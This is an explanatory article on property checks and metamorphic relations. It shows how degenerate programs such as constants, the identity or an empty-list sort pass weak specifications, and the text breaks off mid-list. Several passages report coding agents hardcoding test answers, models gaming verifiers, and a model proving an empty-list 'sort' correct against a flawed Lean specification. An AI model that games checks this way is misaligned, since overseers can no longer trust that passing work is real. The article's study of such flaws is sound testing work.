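# Degenerate Programs That Pass Property Checks and Metamorphic Relations

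## What is a property check, and how can a program pass it without doing the task?

A property check tests a computer program without requiring the right answers in advance. The tester states a condition that every correct output must meet, runs the program on many inputs, and looks for an output that breaks the condition. For a sorting function, the condition might be that the output is in ascending order. Programmers apply such checks to databases, compilers and scientific software, and AI developers use them to grade code that language models write. The conditions are often incomplete, so a program can meet all of them without doing the task. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list would pass the ascending-order check, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

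### Testing without the right answer

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the output a correct program would give. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) uses the example of a function that reverses a list. The tester runs it on [1, 2, 3] and compares the result with [3, 2, 1]. A computer could easily generate thousands of random lists, but somebody would then have to supply the right output for each. Code that computed those outputs would be a second reverse function, as hard to write as the first, and any misunderstanding in the first would probably be repeated in the second.

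A *test oracle* is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of getting one is called the *oracle problem*. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, says the problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources. Some programs have the problem by nature because people write them "in order to determine the answer in the first place", as Elaine Weyuker says in a passage quoted by Barr, Harman and colleagues in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Route-finding is a milder case, because anyone can check that each step of a path through a large network follows a real link, but confirming that no shorter path exists means solving the problem again.

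A *property* is a condition that a program's outputs must satisfy for every allowed input. Checking a property usually requires far less than knowing the correct answer. An input is allowed if it meets the *precondition*. For example, a function that inserts a number into an ordered list may have the precondition that the list is already ordered, in which case the property doesn't apply to its output for an unordered list.

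A *postcondition* is a property that relates one input to its own output. For example, after a program inserts a key and a value into a search tree, looking up that key must return that value. A *metamorphic relation* is a property that relates the outputs of two or more runs on related inputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, for which eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1. A tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the product of the results is 1, without knowing what either result should be. For the route-finder, *MR-Scout* (Xu, Terragni and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that in a network of two-way links, the shortest path from a to b is as long as the shortest path from b to a. The tester runs the program on one input, swaps the endpoints, runs it again, and compares the two lengths.

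A *property-based test* generates many inputs, usually at random, and checks a property on each. The code that produces the inputs is the *generator*. The method dates from *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), which introduced a Haskell tool of about 300 lines that tried each property on 100 random cases and printed any input that broke it. Claessen and Hughes found early on that it is important to check what the generator produces. In one run of 100 tests of a list insertion function, 81 of the lists had at most one element, and it is easy to write a faulty insertion that works on lists that short.

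Metamorphic testing is slightly older. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers discard the tests a program passes, and proposed building new tests from them. Suppose a search program correctly finds a key at position k of a sorted array. Searching for the neighbouring entries should then give k − 1 and k + 1. A program that skips an element when it splits the array may get the first search right but one of these wrong.

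The two traditions overlap, since a property-based test can check a metamorphic relation as easily as a postcondition. Language models now also write these tests. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two LLM-based test writers to test ten programs, including compilers and databases. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the bugs the team reported.

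### Why graders of code-writing models want fresh inputs

Language models give another reason to move away from fixed tests, because a program can store the expected answers. If the only test of a reverse function is [1, 2, 3], a program that returns a stored [3, 2, 1] passes without reversing anything.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, measured how often coding agents do this. They gave each agent, running a model from 2025, a programming problem, left most of the test cases in a file it could open, and held back the rest. On 145 problems with sound tests, the agents wrote memorised answers into their code at most 2.1% of the time. On nine problems with faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers, the rate was 22% to 44%. Agents therefore seem more likely to do this when a valid solution can fail the tests, though nine problems is a small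 sample.

Weak tests matter more when they decide what a model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check called a *verifier* scores a model's outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran a series of verifiers on deliberately wrong programs for toy tasks such as string reversal. A verifier that required exact return values but ran only the visible tests accepted 26 of 100 wrong programs. With hidden tests added, it accepted none. The same weakness is present in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports on 873 recorded attempts at software repairs from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report.

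A grader can use properties to create an unlimited supply of hidden tests, because a generator produces the inputs and nobody has to work out the answers. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that builds AI agents from test suites. Its hidden tests include metamorphic tests, which check whether an agent handles cases beyond those it was built on.

A relation between runs can also expose memorisation. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a verifier that checked only the given trains accepted the list. Renaming the trains exposes the list, because only a rule that doesn't depend on the names still works. They also trained two copies of one model.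 The copy rewarded on the original names increasingly gave lists, while the copy rewarded on the renamed trains did not.

### Permitted programs

What fresh inputs cannot repair is a condition that asks for too little. A *specification* is the whole set of properties a program is checked against, whether by tests or by proof. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a reading for a programming course, describes it as "a region in the space of all possible implementations". The programs inside the region are the *permitted programs*. If R(x, y) stands for "output y is acceptable for input x", they are all the programs P for which R(x, P(x)) holds at every x that meets the precondition. (For a metamorphic relation, the condition runs over pairs of inputs and their outputs instead.)

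Very different programs can satisfy the same specification. In Ernst's lecture slides *Comparing procedure specifications*, one specification requires a program to return "an integer ≥ its argument". Leaving overflow aside, a program can satisfy this by adding five or by squaring. It can also ignore its argument and return the largest integer the language can store. All of these programs pass a check of this specification, so a pass doesn't show which one a programmer wrote or a model found.

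A *degenerate program* satisfies a specification while doing little or none of the intended work. Such programs come from specifications that are *too weak*, which permit wrong behaviour. A specification can also be *too strong* and forbid right behaviour, like the faulty tests in *EvilGenie* that rejected valid answers.

Finding the maximum of a list of whole numbers is about the smallest task that shows the whole mechanism. Two properties come to mind:

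- The output is at least as large as every element of the list.
- The output is an element of the list.

Suppose the numbers are signed 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. A program that always returns that number satisfies the size condition on every list without reading the list. A program that returns the first element satisfies the membership condition on every non-empty list without comparing any elements.

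| Program | Output on [3, 7, 5] | At least as large as every element? | An element of the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the largest storable integer | 2,147,483,647 | yes | no |
| Return the first element | 3 | no | yes |
| Return the largest element | 7 | yes | yes |

For any non-empty list, the largest element satisfies both conditions, and no other output does. Suppose outputs a and b both satisfy them for the same list. Since b is at least as large as every element, and a is an element, b ≥ a. By the same argument, a ≥ b, so a = b. Programs that always satisfy both conditions may differ in method and speed, but they return the same answer.

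The specification applies only to non-empty lists because an empty list has no elements, so no output could satisfy the membership condition. Without this precondition, no program could meet the specification. With it, a program may do anything on an empty list.

Even in a language whose integers have no upper limit, a program can pass the size condition alone without finding the maximum. No constant is large enough for every list, but the sum of the absolute values of the list's elements is. On [3, 7, 5], a program that reads the whole list and returns this sum gives 15 instead of 7.

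Published specifications contain the same mistake. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write formal specifications for Rust programs and proofs that the programs met them. One task was to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it permits [9].

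### Why more inputs do not help

Running more tests after a suspicious pass will not expose a degenerate program. By definition, the program satisfies the stated conditions on every allowed input, and random tests are drawn from those inputs, so every test passes no matter how many are run. Hughes writes of well-chosen test cases that "in the absence of good properties, they are of little value".

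A proof is the extreme case of a property check because it covers every input. Even so, if the proof had to establish only the size condition, the program that returns the largest storable integer would pass as readily as a real maximum function. Wang and colleagues found that, of the generated programs and specifications that the proof checker accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks of the specification's meaning without a flag, although some flags record only a failed attempt at a comparison proof.

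The program that returns the first element always passes the membership condition, but it almost certainly fails if we add the size condition and test it on ten random lists of five different numbers. The first number in each list is the largest one time in five, so the program passes all ten tests with a probability of (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Unlike a degenerate program, code that memorises answers is right on a finite set of inputs and wrong elsewhere, so a fresh input is likely to expose it. More inputs also tend to expose ordinary bugs. A maximum function whose loop stops one element too early returns 5 on [3, 5, 7], which breaks the size condition because 7 is larger, and random lists will soon produce such a case. Some bugs do pass the checks, however. Hughes describes checks on a search tree that test only whether its keys are in order. An insertion function that deleted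 the key instead would pass them. That function still processes the tree, though incorrectly, whereas a set of functions that all return the empty tree would pass the same checks without doing any work.

It can be hard to tell whether a wrong program passed because the properties are too weak or because the generator is too narrow. The first integer generator in the QuickCheck paper draws numbers from −20 to 20. With that generator, a "maximum" function that always returns 20 would pass every test of the size condition. The condition does not permit this program, which fails on the list [21], so the solution is a wider generator.

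*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, addresses a gap in the standard test inputs, which all lie between 0 and 1. One common neural network operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so on those inputs a program that returns its input unchanged gives exactly the right output. The benchmark's hidden tests include the same inputs multiplied by −1, on which that program fails. Testing more numbers between 0 and 1 would not have exposed it. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's solutions relied on a rule of thumb that passed even the held-back tests, because those tests came from the same unrepresentative pool as the visible ones.

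## Which programs pass the usual checks on a sorting function?

Testing a sorting function requires checking that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the same elements as the input. Testers often omit the second check or write it too loosely. Each such gap lets some degenerate program pass, and sorting is simple enough that we can work out which programs those are.

### Checks on the output

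A test for order checks that each element of the output is no larger than the next. The F# tutorial *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, from F# for Fun and Profit, pairs its checks with deliberately bad programs that pass them. For this check, the bad program always returns the empty list. The tutorial also tries a recursive version, which checks that the first element is no larger than the second and that the rest of the list is in order. The same program passes because the two versions are equivalent.

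If the output must also be as long as the input, returning the empty list fails unless the input is empty. But a program can still pass by repeating the first element, turning [1, 2, 3] into [1, 1, 1]. *Vague postconditions and proving correctness of algorithms* (2021), a note for programming students, describes another program that passes. It replaces each element with the list's maximum plus the element's index, counting from zero, so [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 4, 5].

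The maximum-plus-index program also passes a check on its intermediate steps. It imitates selection sort, which repeatedly moves the largest remaining element to the end of the unsorted part. After each step of selection sort, the finished part at the end of the list should be in order, with no element smaller than any in the unsorted part. The program meets both conditions because it works backwards from the end and writes numbers that are never below the maximum. In a test on 1,000 random lists, it passed both this check and the check that the output is in order. A proof that relied on those conditions alone would also hold for this program, even though it doesn't sort.

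These programs lose the input's elements, so the next check requires the output to have the same elements as the input. The blog post *Introduction to Property Based Testing* does this by comparing the two lists as sets. A set records which values occur but not how often, so a program that sorts and drops duplicates passes, turning [2, 2, 1, 3, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. A program that sorts and adds duplicates also passes, for example by turning [2, 1] into [1, 1, 2].

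*Lecture 24*, from a course on program verification, uses the same-set condition for a function that sorts an array of people by age. Comparing counts, according to the notes, would be more precise but takes a little more work to write. The function is written in Go and rearranges the array in place, so it cannot change the length of the caller's array. A program with this restriction can still replace one element with a copy of another. For example, if the elements are numbers, it can turn [0, 0, 1] into [0, 1, 1], which is in order and has the same length and set of values. One such program lists the distinct values in order and then repeats the largest until the length is right.

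The same-counts condition requires every value to occur as often in the output as in the input, so the output must be a rearrangement of the input. This rules out all the programs above, but on its own it allows a program that returns its input unchanged.

The table shows which of these programs satisfy each property on every list. Its last two columns cover metamorphic relations: rearranging the input must not change the output, and sorting twice must give the same result as sorting once.

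| Program | Output on [2, 1, 1] | Ordered | Same length | Same set | Same counts | Input order irrelevant | Twice equals once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the empty list | [] | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Repeat the first element | [2, 2, 2] | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Write maximum plus index | [2, 3, 4] | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Sort and drop duplicates | [1, 2] | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
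| Sort distinct values, repeat the largest | [1, 2, 2] | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Return the input | [2, 1, 1] | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sort correctly | [1, 1, 2] | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The program that repeats the largest value passes five of the six checks: order, length, set and two metamorphic relations. It fails only the check on how many times each value appears, which a tester could reasonably think unnecessary.

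### Why order and equal counts are enough

Suppose each value occurs as many times in one ordered list as in another. If the smallest value occurs three times, it must fill the first three positions of both lists, because a larger value there would come before a smaller one. The next smallest value then fills the next positions in both, and so on to the end. The two lists are therefore identical, so a specification that requires the output to be ordered and to contain each value as many times as the input does permits only one output for each input.

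By the same argument, the kth element of the output is the smallest input value v such that at least k input elements are less than or equal to v. For [2, 1, 1], two elements are at most 1, so the first two elements of the output are 1. All three are at most 2, so the third is 2.

The count check takes some care to code. F# for Fun and Profit first generated every rearrangement of the input and looked for the output among them, which never finished in practice. A list of ten different elements has 3,628,800 rearrangements. Sorting both lists and comparing them would be fast, but it requires the function being tested. The tutorial's final version removes the input's elements from the output one at a time and checks that nothing is missing or left over. The test in *Vague postconditions and proving correctness of algorithms* counts how often each value occurs in each list and compares the counts.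 It caught the maximum-plus-index program on the input [0, 0], for which the program returned [0, 1].

That test gives the sorting function a copy of the list because the fake sort overwrites the list it receives and then returns it. Without the copy, the test would compare the overwritten list with itself, so the tallies would always match and the fake sort would pass.

However, the published code first checks whether the output is empty and, if so, stops without reporting an error. A function that always returns the empty list therefore passes even the strict version of the test, although it violates the "same counts" property. Deleting the early exit would fix this, since the remaining code compares the tallies of empty lists correctly.

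The generator matters too, because only a list with repeated values can expose a program that drops duplicates. If a generator draws ten numbers uniformly from all 32-bit integers, the chance that any two are equal is about one in a hundred million. If it draws them from −20 to 20, the range of the first QuickCheck generator, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat. A narrow range can hide other faults, so a tester can mix lists from narrow and wide ranges.

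### When equal elements are distinguishable

The argument for a single output assumes that tied elements are identical. This is true of integers but not of the people in *Lecture 24*, who have a name and an age. Suppose Ann and Cy are 30 and Bob is 25. Sorting [Ann, Bob, Cy] by age may give [Bob, Ann, Cy] or [Bob, Cy, Ann], since both are in order by age and contain the same people. A group of g different people of the same age can appear in g! orders, and the counts for separate groups multiply, so one group of two and another of three allow 2! · 3! = 12 outputs.

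A *stable* sort keeps tied elements in their input order, which leaves only Bob, Ann, Cy. A test for stability can label each record with its input position before sorting, then check that the positions ascend within each age group. Ordering by age and then by position leaves no ties, so by the argument in the previous section only one output passes. A test on plain integers cannot detect an unstable sort, because swapping two equal integers does not change the output.

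A specification should require stability only if the function's purpose calls for it, and the requirement is too strong if users need only the order by age. A tester can accidentally require stability by comparing the function's output with that of a reference solution, a program already accepted as correct. F# for Fun and Profit suggests comparing against a slow insertion sort, and this check works well for integers. With records, a stable reference solution would make the test reject every unstable sort, even if it orders the ages correctly.

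### Relations between runs

Some tests of sorting use only metamorphic relations and never directly check that the output is in order. F# for Fun and Profit begins with the relation that adding one to every element and then sorting must give the same list as sorting and then adding one. A program that returns its input unchanged passes, since both paths then just add one to every element.

The next relation uses the fact that a sort moves elements. The test appends the smallest storable integer to the list and sorts it, which should give the same result as sorting the original list and putting that integer at the front. Programs that return the input unchanged or return the empty list now fail. However, the tutorial gives a program that passed 100 random tests while checking only the last element. If that element is the smallest storable integer, the program moves it to the front, and otherwise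 it returns the list unchanged.

That program violates the relation on a list that already ends in the smallest storable integer, but the generator is very unlikely to produce such a list. If the program instead moves every copy of that integer at the end of the list to the front, it satisfies the relation on all lists and still doesn't sort the other elements.

A third relation uses no special numbers. Negating every element reverses their order, so negating a list and then sorting it should give the same result as sorting it, negating it and then reversing it. For [1, 0], both give [−1, 0]. This relation catches the program that returns its input and the one that moves the smallest integer. The tutorial points out that a program that always returns the empty list still passes. So does one that repeats the first element, because reversing a list of identical elements has no effect.

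### Counting the permitted programs

On a very small domain, we can count exactly how many wrong programs each condition removes. Consider the seven lists of at most two elements over 0 and 1: [], [0], [1], [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. A function that takes one of these lists and returns one of them has seven possible outputs for each of seven inputs, so there are 7⁷ = 823,543 possible functions. Two programs whose outputs agree on every input count as one function.

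| Conditions | Functions left |
|---|---|
| None | 7⁷ = 823,543 |
| Ordered output | 6⁷ = 279,936 |
| Ordered output; input order irrelevant | 6⁶ = 46,656 |
| Ordered output; input order irrelevant; twice equals once | 1,057 |
| The same three conditions and equal length | 30 |
| The same three conditions and equal counts | 1 |

There are seven lists of at most two elements where each element is 0 or 1, and only [1, 0] is out of order. Requiring ordered output therefore leaves six possible outputs for each input, and about a third of all functions on these lists pass. If the output must not depend on the order of the input, [0, 1] and [1, 0] must have the same output, so outputs can be chosen independently for only six inputs instead of seven.

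For sorting twice to equal sorting once, the function must leave each of its own outputs unchanged. Since [1, 0] shares its output with [0, 1], we only need to count functions on the six ordered lists. If the function leaves k of these lists unchanged, there are C(6, k) ways to choose them, and each of the other 6 − k lists can map to any of the k. This gives C(6, k) · k⁶⁻ᵏ functions. For k from 1 to 6, the counts are 6, 240, 540, 240, 30 and 1, for a total of 1,057. The six functions with k = 1 are the constant functions, including the one that always returns the empty list.

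Equal length splits the problem into three independent parts:

- The empty list must go to itself, so there is 1 way.
- The lists [0] and [1] may both stay unchanged, both become [0] or both become [1], so there are 3 ways.
- The lists [0, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 1] allow 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 ways, by the same formula with three lists instead of six.

The product is 1 · 3 · 10 = 30. One of the 29 wrong functions replaces every element with 0. Its output is in order and has the right length, rearranging the input doesn't change the output, and applying the function again has no further effect.

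Requiring equal counts instead of equal length removes all 29. Equal counts alone would leave four functions, because only [0, 1] and [1, 0] have more than one possible output. These functions return the input, reverse it, sort it in ascending order or sort it in descending order. Adding the order condition leaves only the ascending sort. The two metamorphic relations eliminated almost all the functions that had passed the order check, but they eliminate no further functions when order and equal counts are both required.

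A small domain can make a specification look stronger than it is. Suppose lists contain only 0s and 1s, and the output must be in order and have the same length and the same set of distinct values as the input. For lists of up to two elements, only the correct sort meets these conditions, because a two-element list has no room for the wrong number of copies. For lists of up to three elements, 2⁶ = 64 functions meet them, because six of the three-element lists contain both 0 and 1, and each may become [0, 0, 1] or [0, 1, 1]. Requiring that the output not depend on the order of the input reduces these to four, and requiring that sorting twice give the same result as sorting once leaves three. One is the correct sort, another turns every mixed three-element list into [0, 0, 1], and the third turns every such list into [0, 1, 1].

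### LC0033, a proof that the empty list is correct

F# for Fun and Profit questions whether such programs matter in practice, since people would immediately notice a released sort that only repeated the first element. It considers malicious code unlikely and treats a trivial program that passes mainly as a sign that the designer has overlooked something. That is reasonable when a person writes the code and looks at the results, but automatic methods lack that safeguard. A program repair tool once "fixed" a faulty sort by making it return an empty list, and a language model found the same answer to a task with a formal proof.

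The task comes from work by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs together with proofs that the programs met them. Task LC0033 is written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. The function is supposed to sort a list of integers and remove duplicates. If l is the input and r the output, the specification has two conditions:

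- For every integer x, x is in r if and only if x is in l and r contains x exactly once.
- r is in ascending order.

The model's program returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted its short proof. No x appears in the empty list, so the left side of the first condition is always false. The right side requires x to appear once, so it is always false too. The two sides are therefore equivalent and the condition holds, and the empty list is also sorted.

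The mistake is easiest to see when "if and only if" is split into its two directions. The first requires every element of r to come from l and occur exactly once in r, which rules out duplicates and numbers that aren't in l. The second requires that if x is in l and r contains x exactly once, then x is in r. Every possible output satisfies this, because anything r contains once is already in r, so the second direction doesn't ensure, as it was meant to, that the input's values appear in the output.

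Any sorted list of distinct values from the input therefore satisfies the specification. For [3, 3, 1], the permitted outputs are [], [1], [3] and [1, 3], and only [1, 3] is correct. An input with d distinct values has 2ᵈ permitted outputs, because each value can be either included or left out. With six distinct values, there are 64 permitted outputs, of which 63 are wrong.

Taking the count out of the equivalence repairs the specification. For every x, x must be in r if and only if x is in l, and if x is in r, then r must contain it exactly once. The output then contains each input value once and no other integers. Since the output must also be in order, the argument for ordinary sorting shows that only one output is possible.

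Making the count refer to the input, so that x is in r if and only if l contains x exactly once, would be a different mistake. The specification would then reject any output containing a value that the input repeats, so for [3, 3, 1] it would reject the right answer, [1, 3]. It would also accept [1, 1], because it would not limit the number of copies in the output.

### How the fault survived

LC0033 is one of 161 tasks that Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) presented in *CLEVER* as a remedy for specifications that let trivial programs pass. They criticised an earlier benchmark whose automatically generated specifications could accept a program that always returned zero. People wrote CLEVER's specifications by hand, spending about 25 minutes on each, and then reviewed one another's work for about 15 minutes more.

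Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, later used three AI agents to audit all 161 tasks. They judged 80 of the specifications faulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The audit lists the LC0033 fault under task 34, CLEVER's number for the task. Other sorting tasks have related faults. Task 105 sorts digits and replaces them with their names, but its specification does not check how many times each digit appears, so a program that drops duplicates passes. Task 86 sorts the letters within each word, but its specification does not ensure that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The audit also lists stability for ties among the requirements that specifications can omit.

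A specification that is too weak is hard to notice while writing a correct program, because the correct program satisfies it too. Sosso and colleagues identified 17 flawed tasks where the type of fault suggested a weakened specification. Claude Opus 4.6 produced an implementation with an accepted proof for 13 of them. It did so for only 21 of the other 64 flawed tasks, since many of those faults made the specification impossible to satisfy. The agents found more faults by writing their own specification from the task's description and trying to prove it equivalent to the official one. For LC0033, such a proof fails if the new specification requires the input's values to appear in the output.

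An ordinary unit test would also have exposed the empty-list program. The task includes one, in which the correct output for [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123] is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. The input has six distinct values, so the specification permits 64 outputs, but the test accepts only one. However, the test is in a comment in the Lean file, so the proof checker ignores it. Thakur and colleagues run such tests when they check whether an implementation compiles, but leave them out of their main measure of success because tests cover only some inputs.

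Bursuc and colleagues plan for unit tests as an extra check after the proof, and withhold them from the model so that it can't write a program to fit them. For LC0033, a model that saw the unit test could write a program that returns the stored answer for that one input and the empty list for everything else. The program would pass the test, and Lean would accept a proof that it meets the original specification, because the stored answer is itself an ordered selection without duplicates.

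## Why do constant functions and the identity pass so many relations?

Two trivial functions kept passing the checks on sorting. One always returns the empty list, which makes it a *constant function*, a function whose output is the same for every input. The other is the *identity*, which returns its input unchanged. Both pass because of the form of the relations, which has little to do with sorting. Many relations require the output to stay the same when the input changes in some way, and a constant function's output never changes. Many others require the output to change in the same way as the input, and the identity's output always does.

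### Common relations and the trivial functions that pass them

F# for Fun and Profit describes seven patterns for finding properties to test. They include pairs of functions that undo each other, transformations that leave something unchanged, and operations that have no further effect when repeated. The table lists relations of these kinds and some from ordinary algebra. In it, g is a change to an input, such as rearranging a list, and g·x is x after that change. Each extra check excludes the trivial functions in its row, though other wrong programs may still pass.

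| Relation | Example task | Trivial functions that pass | Cheap extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: f(g·x) = f(x) | Maximum of a list, in any order | Every constant | f([1]) ≠ f([2]) |
| Idempotence: f(f(x)) = f(x) | Removing spaces from the ends of a text | Every constant; the identity | f(" a") = "a" and f("b") = "b" |
| Self-inverse: f(f(x)) = x | Reversing a list | The identity | f([1, 2]) = [2, 1] |
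| Encode, then decode: d(e(x)) = x | Compressing a text | The identity, as both e and d | A long, repetitive text must get shorter |
| Commutativity: f(x, y) = f(y, x) | Addition | Every constant | f(x, 0) = x |
| Associativity: f(f(x, y), z) = f(x, f(y, z)) | Addition | Every constant; returning the first argument; returning the second | f(x, 0) = x and f(0, x) = x |
| Monotonicity: if x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y) | Square root, rounded down | Every constant; the identity | f(4) = 2 and f(9) = 3 |
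| Additivity: f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) | Converting metres to centimetres | Zero; the identity | f(1) = 100 |
| Equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x) | Reversing a list, where g changes each element | The identity; always the empty list | f([1, 2]) = [2, 1] |

Excluding every constant function usually takes two different known outputs or one inequality. If the only extra check on a maximum function were f([1]) = 1, a function that always returns 1 would pass. Requiring f([1]) ≠ f([2]) excludes all constants, and the tester doesn't need to know either output.

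A constant encoder fails the encode-then-decode check on any two different texts, because the decoder would have to turn the same code into both of them. The identity passes because returning a text unchanged loses no information. The relation therefore tests only whether the encoder preserves information. A test of compression must also measure the code's length, and a test of encryption must also check whether the code hides the text.

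### Reversal, idempotence and additivity in full

Reversing a list twice gives back the original, so a tester might check that f(f(x)) = x. Hughes points out that a function that returns its input also passes, since f(f(x)) = f(x) = x, though it fails his unit test on [1, 2, 3].

Many other functions also pass the double-reverse check, f(f(x)) = x. On the six possible orders of the elements 1, 2 and 3, a function satisfies it exactly when it either leaves each list unchanged or swaps it with one other. There are 76 such functions, of which 1 swaps no pairs, 15 swap one pair, 45 swap two and 15 swap three. Reversal is one of them. Another swaps only [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. A program that makes this swap and returns every other list unchanged passes both the double-reverse check and Hughes's unit test.

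Idempotence, f(f(x)) = f(x), suits operations that tidy something up, such as removing spaces from the ends of a text, because repeating them should change nothing. If f always returns c, then f(f(x)) = f(c) = c, which equals f(x). If f is the identity, both sides are x. As in the count of sorting functions, f only has to leave each of its own outputs unchanged. A constant function leaves one text unchanged, the identity leaves every text unchanged, and the intended function leaves some unchanged, but the relation doesn't specify which. A function that deletes every space therefore passes, and so does one that capitalizes every letter.

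Additivity requires f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Converting whole metres to centimetres satisfies it, since converting two lengths and adding the results is the same as converting their sum. A function that always returns 0 also passes, because 0 = 0 + 0. No other constant function does, since c = c + c only when c = 0.

For whole numbers, the functions that satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) are those that multiply by a fixed number k. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) = 0. Since 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, we get f(3) = 3f(1), and likewise f(n) = n · f(1) for every positive n. Negative numbers follow from f(n) + f(−n) = f(0) = 0. The zero function has k = 0, the identity has k = 1, and the right conversion has k = 100. Checking a single known value, f(1) = 100, would rule out all but the right conversion. With 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow, 2³² functions pass, or about 4.3 billion.

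### A rule about constants

Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *GENMORPH*, built a tool that searches for metamorphic relations automatically. They write a relation between two runs as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If two inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, their outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. For a program that squares numbers, Rᵢ could be x₁ = −x₂ and Rₒ could be f(x₁) = f(x₂). The same form works for three or more runs.

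Suppose Rₒ compares the outputs only with one another and holds when they all equal some value c. Then the function that always returns c satisfies the relation.

The constant function returns c for any inputs that satisfy Rᵢ, so the relation requires Rₒ(c, …, c), which is true by assumption. This also holds when an input is itself an earlier output, as in f(f(x)), because the function still returns c. The argument does not depend on Rᵢ, so no choice of inputs can make the constant function fail.

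A constant function f(x) = c passes any number of relations if they all hold when every output is c. When each relation is a plain equality between outputs, such as f(x) = f(−x), this is true for every c, so adding more of them doesn't rule out any constant function. Similarly, a language model rewarded only for agreeing with itself can score perfectly by always giving the same answer.

We can find which constants pass a relation by replacing every output with c and solving for c. The exponential function's relation eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1 becomes c · c = 1, so a program that always returns 1 passes. The route-finder's relation requires the path from a to b to be as long as the path from b to a. This becomes c = c, so a program that always returns the same length passes, whatever that length is.

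Relations that each permit some constant can still exclude all constants together if they don't share one. Consider two facts about the cosine:

- cos(x + π) = −cos(x). This becomes c = −c, so only 0 passes.
- cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1. This becomes c = 2c² − 1, so only 1 and −1/2 pass.

No constant satisfies both cos(x + π) = −cos(x) and cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, but a wrong program still can. A program that computes cos(3x) instead of cos(x) passes the first because adding π to x adds 3π inside the cosine, which flips the sign. It passes the second because the double-angle formula holds for every angle, including 3x.

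The identity passes a relation if the relation is still true for all inputs after we replace each f(x) with x. Additivity becomes x + y = x + y, and monotonicity becomes "if x ≤ y, then x ≤ y", so the identity passes both. The relation f(−x) = f(x) becomes −x = x, which is false for x = 1, so the identity fails it.

### What can exclude a constant

A relation can rule out a function that always returns c only if it mentions something other than the outputs being compared, such as an input value or a known output, or if it fails when all the outputs are equal. A relation of the second kind requires some outputs to differ, even if it is written as an equation. For example, f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 requires f(x + 1) and f(x) to differ, so a constant function would have to satisfy c = c + 1, which is impossible.

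F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014) shows how comparing an output with an input can expose a constant function. It describes a malicious developer who writes wrong code that passes whatever tests exist. The task is to add two numbers, and the first two properties are that the order of the numbers doesn't matter and that adding 1 twice is the same as adding 2. Both properties compare outputs only with one another, so the developer submits a function that always returns 0. The tester then requires that adding 0 to x gives x, and the constant function fails for every x except 0.

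The developer's next function adds correctly if either number is below 10 and otherwise multiplies. It passes all three properties, because two of them always involve a 0, 1 or 2, and the third only requires that order not matter, which is also true of multiplication. But it fails associativity on 8, 2 and 10, giving 20 for 8 + (2 + 10) and 100 for (8 + 2) + 10, because the last step multiplies 10 by 10. Every constant function satisfies associativity, so a relation that can't rule out constants can still catch other wrong programs.

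A relation that mentions an input value can still accept a constant function. For a program that raises k to the power e, Ayerdi and colleagues' tool found the relation that kᵉ⁻¹ equals kᵉ divided by k. A program that always returns 0 passes whenever k isn't 0, since 0 = 0/k. The relation does catch subtler mistakes. In one altered program, which lacked the line that repeatedly squares the base, both (−128)² and (−128)¹ came out as −128. Dividing the first by −128 gives 1, not −128.

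An inequality would exclude a program that always returns 0. Ayerdi and colleagues discuss one such candidate, which requires kᵉ⁻¹ and kᵉ to differ. They reject it because the two powers can be equal when k is 0 or 1, so the relation would raise false alarms on a correct program. Their tool looks for relations with no false alarms, so it would discard this one unless a precondition excluded those two bases.

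Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, ran into the same difficulty with a small calculator. They tried four relations on 100 random pairs of digits:

- Swapping the two numbers leaves the result the same.
- Adding a constant to both numbers leaves the result the same.
- Subtracting a constant from both numbers leaves the result the same.
- Multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 increases the result.

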